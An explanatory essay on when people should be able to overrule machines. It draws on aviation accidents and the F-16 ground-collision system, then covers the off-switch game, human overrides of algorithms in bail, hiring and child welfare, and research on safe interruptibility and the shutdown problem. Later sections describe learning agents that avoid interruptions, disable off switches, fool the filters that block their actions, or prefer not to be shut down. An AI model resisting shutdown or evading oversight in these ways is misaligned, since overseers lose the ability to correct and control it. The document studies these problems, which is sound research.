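The filter has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to predict where the aircraft is heading as well as measure its current state. In theory such a filter can guarantee safety whatever the pilot commands, but the guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model used for the prediction, or if the measurements are wrong. Airbus's computers drop some or all of their protections when they detect certain faults, such as disagreeing sensors, and the pilot can then exceed the limits those protections enforced.

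### The argument for a final human say

The argument against hard limits is that the person must be able to overrule the system, because the person knows things that the sensors do not detect and bears responsibility for the outcome, and because the system will sometimes be wrong.

A pilot can look out of the window, talk to air traffic control and remember what the flight is supposed to be doing, whereas a computer has only the inputs its designers provided. But pilots also get much of their information from instruments, which may depend on the same broken sensor as the computer. Human senses also fail. A pilot who has lost sight of the horizon at night may feel level while the aircraft is banking towards the ground. Pilots can also lose all awareness by fainting.

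The premise about responsibility is based on fairness, since it is wrong to blame a captain for an outcome the captain could not change. This shows that responsibility and authority should go together, but not that the pilot should have both. A regulator could hold the manufacturer responsible for whatever a hard limit does. Passengers also have an interest in arriving alive, regardless of who would be to blame if they didn't.

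The system will sometimes be wrong, because designers cannot foresee every situation. But people also make mistakes, and they may freeze or act too late. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a review of fighter and attack aircraft accidents that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began for the US Air Force in 2003. Mapes found that most of the deaths occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. An earlier analysis had lacked the number of hours flown, so he obtained those figures to calculate rates. Comparing human and machine errors requires the same kind of figures.

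Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs more support. An override helps only if the person notices the problem, has time to act and does the right thing. A person who is mistaken can also use it.

### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R approached Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board. The A300 is an older design than the A320 and has a conventional control column. Its pilots could override the autopilot by pushing the column hard enough, so in theory they had final control.

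The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese report, traces the accident to a slip by the first officer, who was flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he triggered the go lever on the throttles. This selected go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but the crew did not manage to. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of them engaged both autopilots, possibly for help returning to the normal descent path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots commanded a climb.

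The first officer kept pushing the column forward to descend, as the captain had instructed. The Japanese commission explains that a hard enough push disconnected the autopilot from the elevators but left it in control of the horizontal stabiliser. The autopilot trimmed the nose up against the pilot's push, moving the stabiliser from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit, within about 18 seconds. On the MAX, too, an automatic system moved the stabiliser against the pilot's elevator input.

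The autopilots disengaged after about 30 seconds, but this did not undo the trim. As the angle of attack rose, another protection, alpha floor, increased the thrust to prevent a stall, which raised the nose further. The captain took over, briefly reduced the thrust and then decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, then stalled and crashed, leaving only seven survivors. The crash came 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever.

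The crew had little chance of noticing the stabiliser move. Its position indicators and trim wheels were not always in the pilots' view, and the cockpit was dark. During development, Airbus had included a sound to warn of stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator said it sounded too often during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce this, and Airbus removed the warning whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission also thought that the captain either did not realise the autopilots were on or believed he could keep overriding them. If he believed he could, his experience on the Boeing 747 may have misled him.

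Airbus had already issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled on the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and the airline had not yet modified this aircraft. The aircraft stayed above 400 feet the whole time the autopilots were on, so the modification would probably have disconnected them before much of the trim had built up. After the crash, Airbus reclassified the change as mandatory. The commission recommended going further, so that a crew could safely take control at any height and in any phase of flight by applying enough force to the column.

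The case supports the argument for giving a human the final say, because the crew knew that they meant to land and the autopilot could not detect this. The support is only partial, because the crew did not understand what their own aircraft was doing. The case also complicates the premise about responsibility, since the commission attributed twelve factors to the pilots, the airline, the manufacturer and the French regulator. The commission doubted that training could fully prepare crews for such situations, because people think less well under severe stress, and it asked for a review of the design.

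### SAS 751

The pilots of SAS Flight 751 did not know that a system was counteracting their actions. On 27 December 1991, their McDonnell Douglas MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke loose at about lift-off, entered the engines and damaged the fans. The engines began to surge, meaning that the airflow through them repeatedly broke down.

The pilots throttled back the right engine slightly. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the throttle control switched at the same time to an automatic mode called Automatic Thrust Restoration, which increased the throttle setting as the aircraft climbed. The extra thrust made the surging worse. The left engine began to surge 39 seconds later, but the crew did not notice. Both engines failed less than 80 seconds into the flight, at about 3,200 feet. The crew crash-landed in a field, where the fuselage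 broke into three pieces. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81* records that all 129 people on board survived.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-81 (MD-81) OY-KHO, Friday 27 December 1991* quotes the official findings that nobody at SAS had known about the restoration function and that it increased engine power without the pilots' knowledge. The investigators treated this as a contributory cause, along with the lack of training in recognising and stopping engine surges. They mainly blamed the airline's routines for removing ice, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1993).

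It is uncertain how much the restored thrust mattered, because the ice had already damaged the engines and the right one might have failed even at lower power. Even so, the case shows that the argument for giving pilots the final say assumes they know when the automation is acting against them. The pilots of Flight 751 reduced the thrust, and an automatic function they had never heard of then increased it again. A control wheel that pushes back at least alerts a pilot to a conflict, but these pilots had no such cue that their command had been reversed. They could not overrule a function they did not know about, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for failing to do so.

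### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, which has hard limits like those of the A320. One of the three units that measured its speed, altitude and angles began sending false values in short spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the nose down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

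The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, according to a FlightGlobal article on the report. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that 119 people were injured.

The computers' method for rejecting false data was generally very effective. It failed when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, according to the findings quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* reports that the unit also sent the false values without marking them as invalid. The aircraft therefore kept a protection that it should have dropped. Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes when it developed the software in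 the early 1990s.

This is strong evidence that hard limits can be wrong, but weaker evidence that a soft limit would have prevented the injuries. The pilots in both MAX crashes took more than ten seconds to start trimming against MCAS, whereas this command lasted less than two. A pilot with full authority might have shortened the recovery or resisted the second pitch-down, but could hardly have prevented the first. ATSB reports that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one of the three units would not affect it. This addressed the cause without changing whether the pilot or the system had final authority.

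The failure was also rare. The investigators knew of no other pitch-down caused by this weakness in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Hobbs and colleagues cite one failure in a billion flight hours as commercial aviation's threshold for "extremely improbable". One event in 28 million hours is about 36 times that rate. However, a rate based on a single event is very rough, and the comparison leaves out any accidents that the same protection prevented.

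### The Air Force's ground-collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a fighter is about to hit the ground. It is meant to prevent crashes in which the aircraft is working but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

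*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why the warnings the Air Force had tried were not enough. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often comes when the pilot has the situation under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. Pilots who are overloaded or unconscious miss it. More training did not prevent these crashes, and pilots' flying experience did not affect how often they happened.

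Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and then pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain ahead. If the path touches the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Because it checks whether recovery is still possible, it can wait until the last moment. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that it acts only after a human pilot would have acted. In the situations it is meant for, the pilot is usually no longer making a decision that the system could overrule.

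Three requirements govern the design, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system stays inactive. Software also monitors the components and determines whether an automatic recovery would be safe. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in order to reduce unwanted interventions.

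The developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their own comfort, to find out when an intervention would annoy them. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the time available to the system its "nuisance budget". It runs from the moment a recovery would no longer be a nuisance to the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground.

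#### The pilot's override

The developers changed their minds about how much authority to leave the pilot. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flying in the back seat of a modified F-16 during test flights in 1998, says that the test team at first let the pilot override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. Tests then showed that even a slight input in the wrong direction could be dangerous. An override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

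The team therefore stopped the pilot from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within the limit on angle of attack, because that could only help. The pilot could also cancel the system at any time with a switch at the base of the control stick, or by pushing the stick with a force of 19 pounds (9 kg). A disoriented pilot cannot spoil the recovery by moving the stick slightly, but one who knows that the system is wrong can deliberately stop it. Lockheed Martin confirms that the version now in service has a pilot override, and Lyons and colleagues write that pilots can switch the system on or off during operations.

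#### The record

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at more than 8 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Because the pilot was unconscious, he could not have responded to a warning or used a manual override.

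Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each organisation counted. Deciding what counts as a save can also be hard. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center attributes three F-22 saves to the software, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite.

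These organisations built or bought the system, and a list of saves doesn't show how often it failed to act or acted unnecessarily. But the saves are better evidence than most claims about prevented accidents. In the Arizona case, the cockpit recording shows the dive and the automatic recovery, and the pilot could not have been flying. Before Auto GCAS entered service, its developers tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries, and Shapiro reports no failures.

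A protection that works may still change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust in the system. The researchers also warned that pilots who trust it too much might fly more aggressively, or use its display symbols to judge how close they can get to the ground. The study did not measure whether this happens. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog, had directed the 1998 flight tests, so the study was not fully independent of the programme.

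Other forces are now adopting the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) says Israel will soon install it on its F-16s.

### Which designs the cases favour

These cases suggest that an override should give the person complete control of what they are trying to correct. On China Airlines 140, the first officer's push overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser, which was worse than either having full control. The Auto GCAS team reached a similar conclusion after tests showed that mixing small human inputs into an automatic recovery could make it fail. When a person and a system disagree, letting one of them carry out the manoeuvre is safer than blending their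 commands.

The Nagoya and SAS accidents are also a reason to tell people when a system has acted against them, because the authority to overrule it is of little use if they do not know it has acted. The Nagoya crew needed a warning that the stabiliser was moving, and the SAS pilots needed to know that thrust restoration existed and had activated.

A system should be able to act first when the danger is unmistakable and a person has no time to respond. Auto GCAS meets these conditions, and the pilot can still cancel it. Such a system must check its data very carefully, because a false reading can do harm just as quickly. On Qantas 72, a better check on the sensors would have protected the passengers, but an override would have come too late to prevent the first pitch-down.

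None of this settles the disagreement between Airbus and Boeing. No pilot in the four cases needed to exceed a limit that was based on correct data, and in no case did a hard limit save an airliner from its pilot's mistake. Accident reports are a poor source of such successes, because a flight that a protection has saved may never have an accident to investigate. Auto GCAS is also an unusually easy case, because no pilot wants to hit the ground. An airliner's pilot may occasionally have a good reason to bank more steeply than the designers allowed, for instance to avoid another aircraft. A soft limit lets the pilot do this, but it also allows a steep bank made by mistake.

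## When the power to overrule a machine improves the result

Whether a pilot should be able to exceed an aircraft's limits depends on how often pilots and computers make mistakes, and on how much harm those mistakes do. Accident reports contain little of this data. A simple mathematical game shows which quantities matter. Researchers have measured some of them in hiring offices, bail courts and a child-welfare hotline, where people regularly overrule a computer's advice.

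### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action on a person's behalf. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has only an uncertain estimate of *U*, the action's value to them. It can act without asking, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or presses the off switch, which yields 0.

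Suppose the person never makes a mistake. They allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative, so waiting yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than *U* and never less than 0. The same must then be true on average:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

E stands for the average over everything the robot is uncertain about. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the better of acting and switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, even if the robot is almost certain that it is good. But the proof assumes that waiting does no harm. It would do serious harm in the F-16's ground-collision system, which acts when the pilot has no time left to answer.

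The proof also depends on the person's choice being related to *U*. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting could never yield more than the better of acting and switching off.

#### Two worked examples

Suppose a program proposes to rebook a traveller's flight. The change has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the traveller and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. If the program acts without asking, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so it would do better to switch itself off. If it lets the traveller decide, and the traveller never makes a mistake, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the traveller blocks every bad change.

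Now suppose the traveller blocks a good change or approves a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring then yields 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off if *e* is below about 0.43, so it is worth asking even a traveller who is wrong two times in five.

A better program might have a 0.9 chance of proposing a good change and a 0.1 chance of proposing a bad one. Acting then yields 9 − 2 = 7, and deferring yields 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*. Deferring is better only if *e* is below about 0.18. A traveller who errs a quarter of the time would therefore improve the weaker program's result but worsen the better one's.

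| Chance that the change is good | Acting yields | Deferring yields | Deferring is the best option if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

People therefore need better judgment to improve on the results of a more reliable machine. This is awkward for designers, because people get less practice at correcting a machine that is usually right.

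The kind of mistake the traveller makes also matters. Suppose that, with the 0.9 program, the traveller blocks good changes at rate *a* and approves bad ones at rate *b*. Deferring to the traveller is better than acting only if 9*a* + 2*b* is less than 2. Even a traveller who caught every bad change would do more harm than good if they blocked over 22 per cent of the good ones.

#### People who err less when more is at stake

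A fixed error rate is a simplification, because people usually take more care over large losses than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the person allows an action at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)). The person is almost always right when *β* is close to zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large. With *β* at 5, the traveller would block a +10 change 12 per cent of the time but approve a −20 change only 2 per cent of the time. Deferring would then yield about 7.9 with the 0.9 program, which is better than acting. With *β* at 10, it would yield about 6.3, which is worse.

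If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is:

Δ = *σ*² E[π′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person reverses the robot's best guess. Waiting for the person helps more when the robot is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad ones, and less when the person often reverses the robot's well-founded guesses. The paper's extreme example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

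*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about what they want. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that level made it more inclined to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

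Even a perfectly rational person can be wrong to press the off switch if they lack a fact that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to people and machines that have different information. In this version, a rational machine always defers to a better-informed person and never to a worse-informed one. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine less likely to defer. Whether an override helps therefore depends on what the person knows that the machine doesn't, and whether they use it well.

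### How well people overrule algorithms

Managers often meet applicants whom a hiring test has scored only by questionnaire, and may notice charm, nerves or a good reason for a gap in employment. If these impressions were useful, managers who overruled the test more often should have hired better people.

By contrast, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who appeared to overrule a job test more often than others with similar pools of applicants made worse hires on average. The study covered 15 firms that introduced the test for low-skilled service work. The test arrived at 131 locations at different times, which let the researchers compare hiring with and without it, according to an earlier version of the paper (Li, Hoffman and Kahn). Workers hired with the test stayed 15 per cent longer, according to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*.

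The study shows that these managers' exceptions were usually mistakes, judged by how long the hires stayed. But length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good hire, since an excellent worker may leave early for a better job. The finding is also an average, so some managers may have overruled the test well.

#### Judges and bail

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, could distinguish the good judges from the bad ones. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm predicts the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention before trial. The judge makes the final decision.

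These decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Outcomes are therefore missing for people whom a judge detained but the algorithm would have released. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers used the behaviour of those defendants to estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient.

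On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges apparently differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They did not overrule it less often, or in visibly different cases. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which predicted a lot. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups were similar in demographics, politics and years on the bench, but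 the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The judges' survey answers were consistent with this. Weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting monetary bail, while better judges reported giving more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. These explanations are less certain than the main result because the researchers did not experimentally change what the judges considered.

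The comparison is fair only if the judges' job was to reduce misconduct. A judge who released a single parent out of concern for the children might look like a poor forecaster. In this city the law largely bars judges from considering such reasons, and the results were similar under several definitions of misconduct. In a hospital or a welfare office, where people legitimately pursue several aims, an override that looks mistaken by one measure may be sensible because it serves another aim.

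A judge's right to overrule the machine should depend on that judge's record. The average result got worse when every judge could overrule it, but removing the right from all of them would lose the contribution of the best judges. A court cannot pick out those judges by seniority, so it has to keep records of how each judge's overrides turned out.

#### Call screeners and a faulty score

The algorithm in the bail study was working properly, but a faulty one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare test of whether people notice when the machine is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk of later trouble. The tool marked an investigation as mandatory when the predicted risk of a child being removed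 from home was highest, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those where the law left the workers no choice.

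The workers used the tool, and their choices moved closer to its scores, though the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. They still overruled it, and did so more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases it marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it marked mandatory by mistake.

The screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range. This supports the screeners' judgement, but nobody investigated the calls they turned away, so the outcomes cannot show how many of those calls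 they were wrong to turn away.

The screeners had advantages that many supervisors of algorithms lack. They heard the call, and they could look up the correct family records in the same data system the tool had drawn its zeros from. The captains on the two fatal 737 MAX flights, by contrast, had displays that depended on the faulty vane. The screeners had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later, who had always had a score to look at, would do as well. If they would not, a skill that makes overrides valuable could disappear as the people who have it retire.

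These results are compatible with those from the bail courts. The screeners had good independent information, and their machine was sometimes badly wrong. The off-switch game favours a human decision under those conditions. Most of the judges overruled a fairly reliable machine based on information that did not help them predict misconduct.

### When people use the power they have

A person who can overrule a machine may do so too often or too rarely. "Algorithm aversion" is researchers' term for the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and "automation bias" is their term for the tendency to follow it despite contrary evidence. In the rebooking example, algorithm aversion leads the traveller to block good changes, and automation bias leads them to approve bad ones.

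How a machine presents its output affects these tendencies. A system can show a judge only a predicted risk, or it can add a recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes evidence that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared judges' decisions with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

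The recommendation told the judges nothing new about the defendant, so Albright suggests that it changed how easily they could defend certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the defendant commits a crime. The same advice makes detention harder to justify, even though the judge keeps full legal authority to order it.

Public scrutiny also changes how judges respond to algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so following the recommendations more often did not noticeably improve the decisions. Fear of blame may therefore lead people to give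 up the final say, which complicates the argument that they should hold it because they bear the responsibility.

Even so, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that users will knowingly accept less accuracy to have this control. An override can therefore improve the overall result even if each adjustment makes a forecast slightly worse, because without it people may ignore the algorithm altogether. This argument is strongest when the permitted adjustment is small, and it would not justify letting a judge with a poor record reverse every recommendation.

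### How interruptions can teach a machine to avoid them

All of these algorithms gave advice and left the action to people. Overruling a machine that acts and keeps learning is harder because the machine also learns from each intervention. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adopts the behaviour that brings the most reward. If an interruption reduces its reward, the agent may learn to avoid whatever leads to interruptions.

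Orseau and Armstrong explain this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. The robot then gets no reward, so the average reward for working outside is about 0.5. It therefore learns to stay inside and sort boxes, which nobody wanted. It does this because the person's interventions made outdoor work less rewarding than sorting, not because it has an instinct for self-preservation.

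More worryingly, an agent could learn to disable the button. Pausing the learning whenever someone presses the button may not help. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if the press ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward in that trial than it would have otherwise. The paper instead proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps receiving rewards as if nothing had happened.

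#### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

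Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. After each step it moves the estimate towards:

reward received + *γ* × (value of the best next action)

The factor *γ*, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the formula uses the best next action, it does not matter that a person forced the agent to do something else. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible.

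A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes. If a person has forced that action, the estimate includes its low value. The proof that Sarsa is not safely interruptible uses an agent that can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving to a place where people may interrupt it. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account stays where it is and nobody ever interrupts it. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When a person interrupts the agent, the update uses an action that the agent would have chosen itself.

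The theorems apply only to long-run behaviour in a finite environment where the agent can reach every situation from every other and keeps trying every action. An agent that people always interrupt at the same point might never learn what happens after it. The agent must therefore ignore some interruptions early in training, with the chance that it obeys rising gradually to certainty, which would be unsafe for a machine that can injure someone from the start.

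Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must learn to resist interruption. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can have the same property.

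#### Which algorithms learn to get around people

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies arrangements in which a person or a filter can replace the action an agent has chosen. It finds that training methods that look only at total reward, such as evolution strategies, give the agent two incentives to get around the supervisor. The agent can steer towards situations where the supervisor intervenes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch beforehand. It can also shape its choices so that they do not trigger an intervention, as in an earlier experiment the paper cites, where an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

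How a learning algorithm responds to interventions depends on whether its learning rule uses the actions that the agent chose or those that a person substituted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, instead divided algorithms by whether they learn about the behaviour they are currently following, as Sarsa does and Q-learning does not. Langlois and Everitt showed that this division was wrong, because one version of Sarsa ignores interventions in the long run just as Q-learning does.

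An agent that ignores interventions, learning as if its chosen actions always took effect, will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors, because a broken motor also replaces the chosen action with something else. Developers have to decide which changes to an agent's actions it should learn from.

### Agents that can plan around their off switch

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions, but a more capable agent might foresee its first shutdown and act to prevent it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for agents that tolerate or assist people's attempts to alter them or turn them off. One of their ideas was to make an agent indifferent to being turned off.

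*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why this is difficult. They concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under some ordinary-looking assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome when the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. An agent that distinguishes outcomes finely enough to be useful will usually have one of these preferences. A more patient agent will sacrifice more now to influence a later shutdown.

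Indifference to shutdown is too fragile to solve the problem. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long run that each earn 10. If the payoff for the long run rose to 11, the agent would prefer it and have a reason to resist an early shutdown.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. "Preference" here means only that the agent reliably picks one option over another. The agent should choose at random between runs of different lengths, however good or bad either becomes. Thornley compares this to someone who always picks mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but picks at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Under further conditions, such an agent will not give up anything to make its run longer or shorter.

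To train this behaviour, developers reduce the reward each time the agent repeats a run length it has chosen before, and hide its earlier choices from it. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In 500 new written problems, each model could accept a lower score for every run length in return for a better chance of a long run. Before training, the average probability of choosing this option was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. After training, it was 0.30 and 0.23. The option was the most likely choice in more than half of the problems before training, and in 1 per cent or fewer afterwards.

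This evidence is encouraging but early. The models chose between labelled options with stated scores, and did not control anything that people were trying to switch off. Llama also overgeneralised from its training, becoming less likely to influence the shutdown time even when doing so improved its score at every run length.

#### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this approach sacrifices too much performance. In one example, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps, enough to reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The objection is strongest when the agent is supposed to decide how long to work, and matters less if a person sets the length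 of the job.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest, because they leave out what an agent can learn from being asked to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would otherwise prefer to keep running may prefer to stop when asked, because the request is a sign that continuing could be disastrous. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, which is weaker when people make mistakes.

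The rebooking program shows how large that weakness can be. Suppose the traveller errs 5 per cent of the time and presses the off switch. For the program whose proposals are good 90 per cent of the time, the press raises the chance that this proposal is bad from 10 to 68 per cent, so the program should stop. For the program whose proposals are good 99 per cent of the time, the chance rises only from 1 to 16 per cent. Going ahead would still be worth about +5 on average, so a program that treated the press purely as evidence would carry on.

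If a bad change caused a loss of 500 instead of 20, the 99 per cent program would still act when nobody objected, but a press would stop it. Thorstad's argument concerns catastrophes, where it is strongest because the possible loss is enormous. It still requires the agent to give weight to the loss and to estimate its own reliability correctly. An agent that wrongly put its reliability at 99.99 per cent would act despite the press, even with a possible loss of 500.

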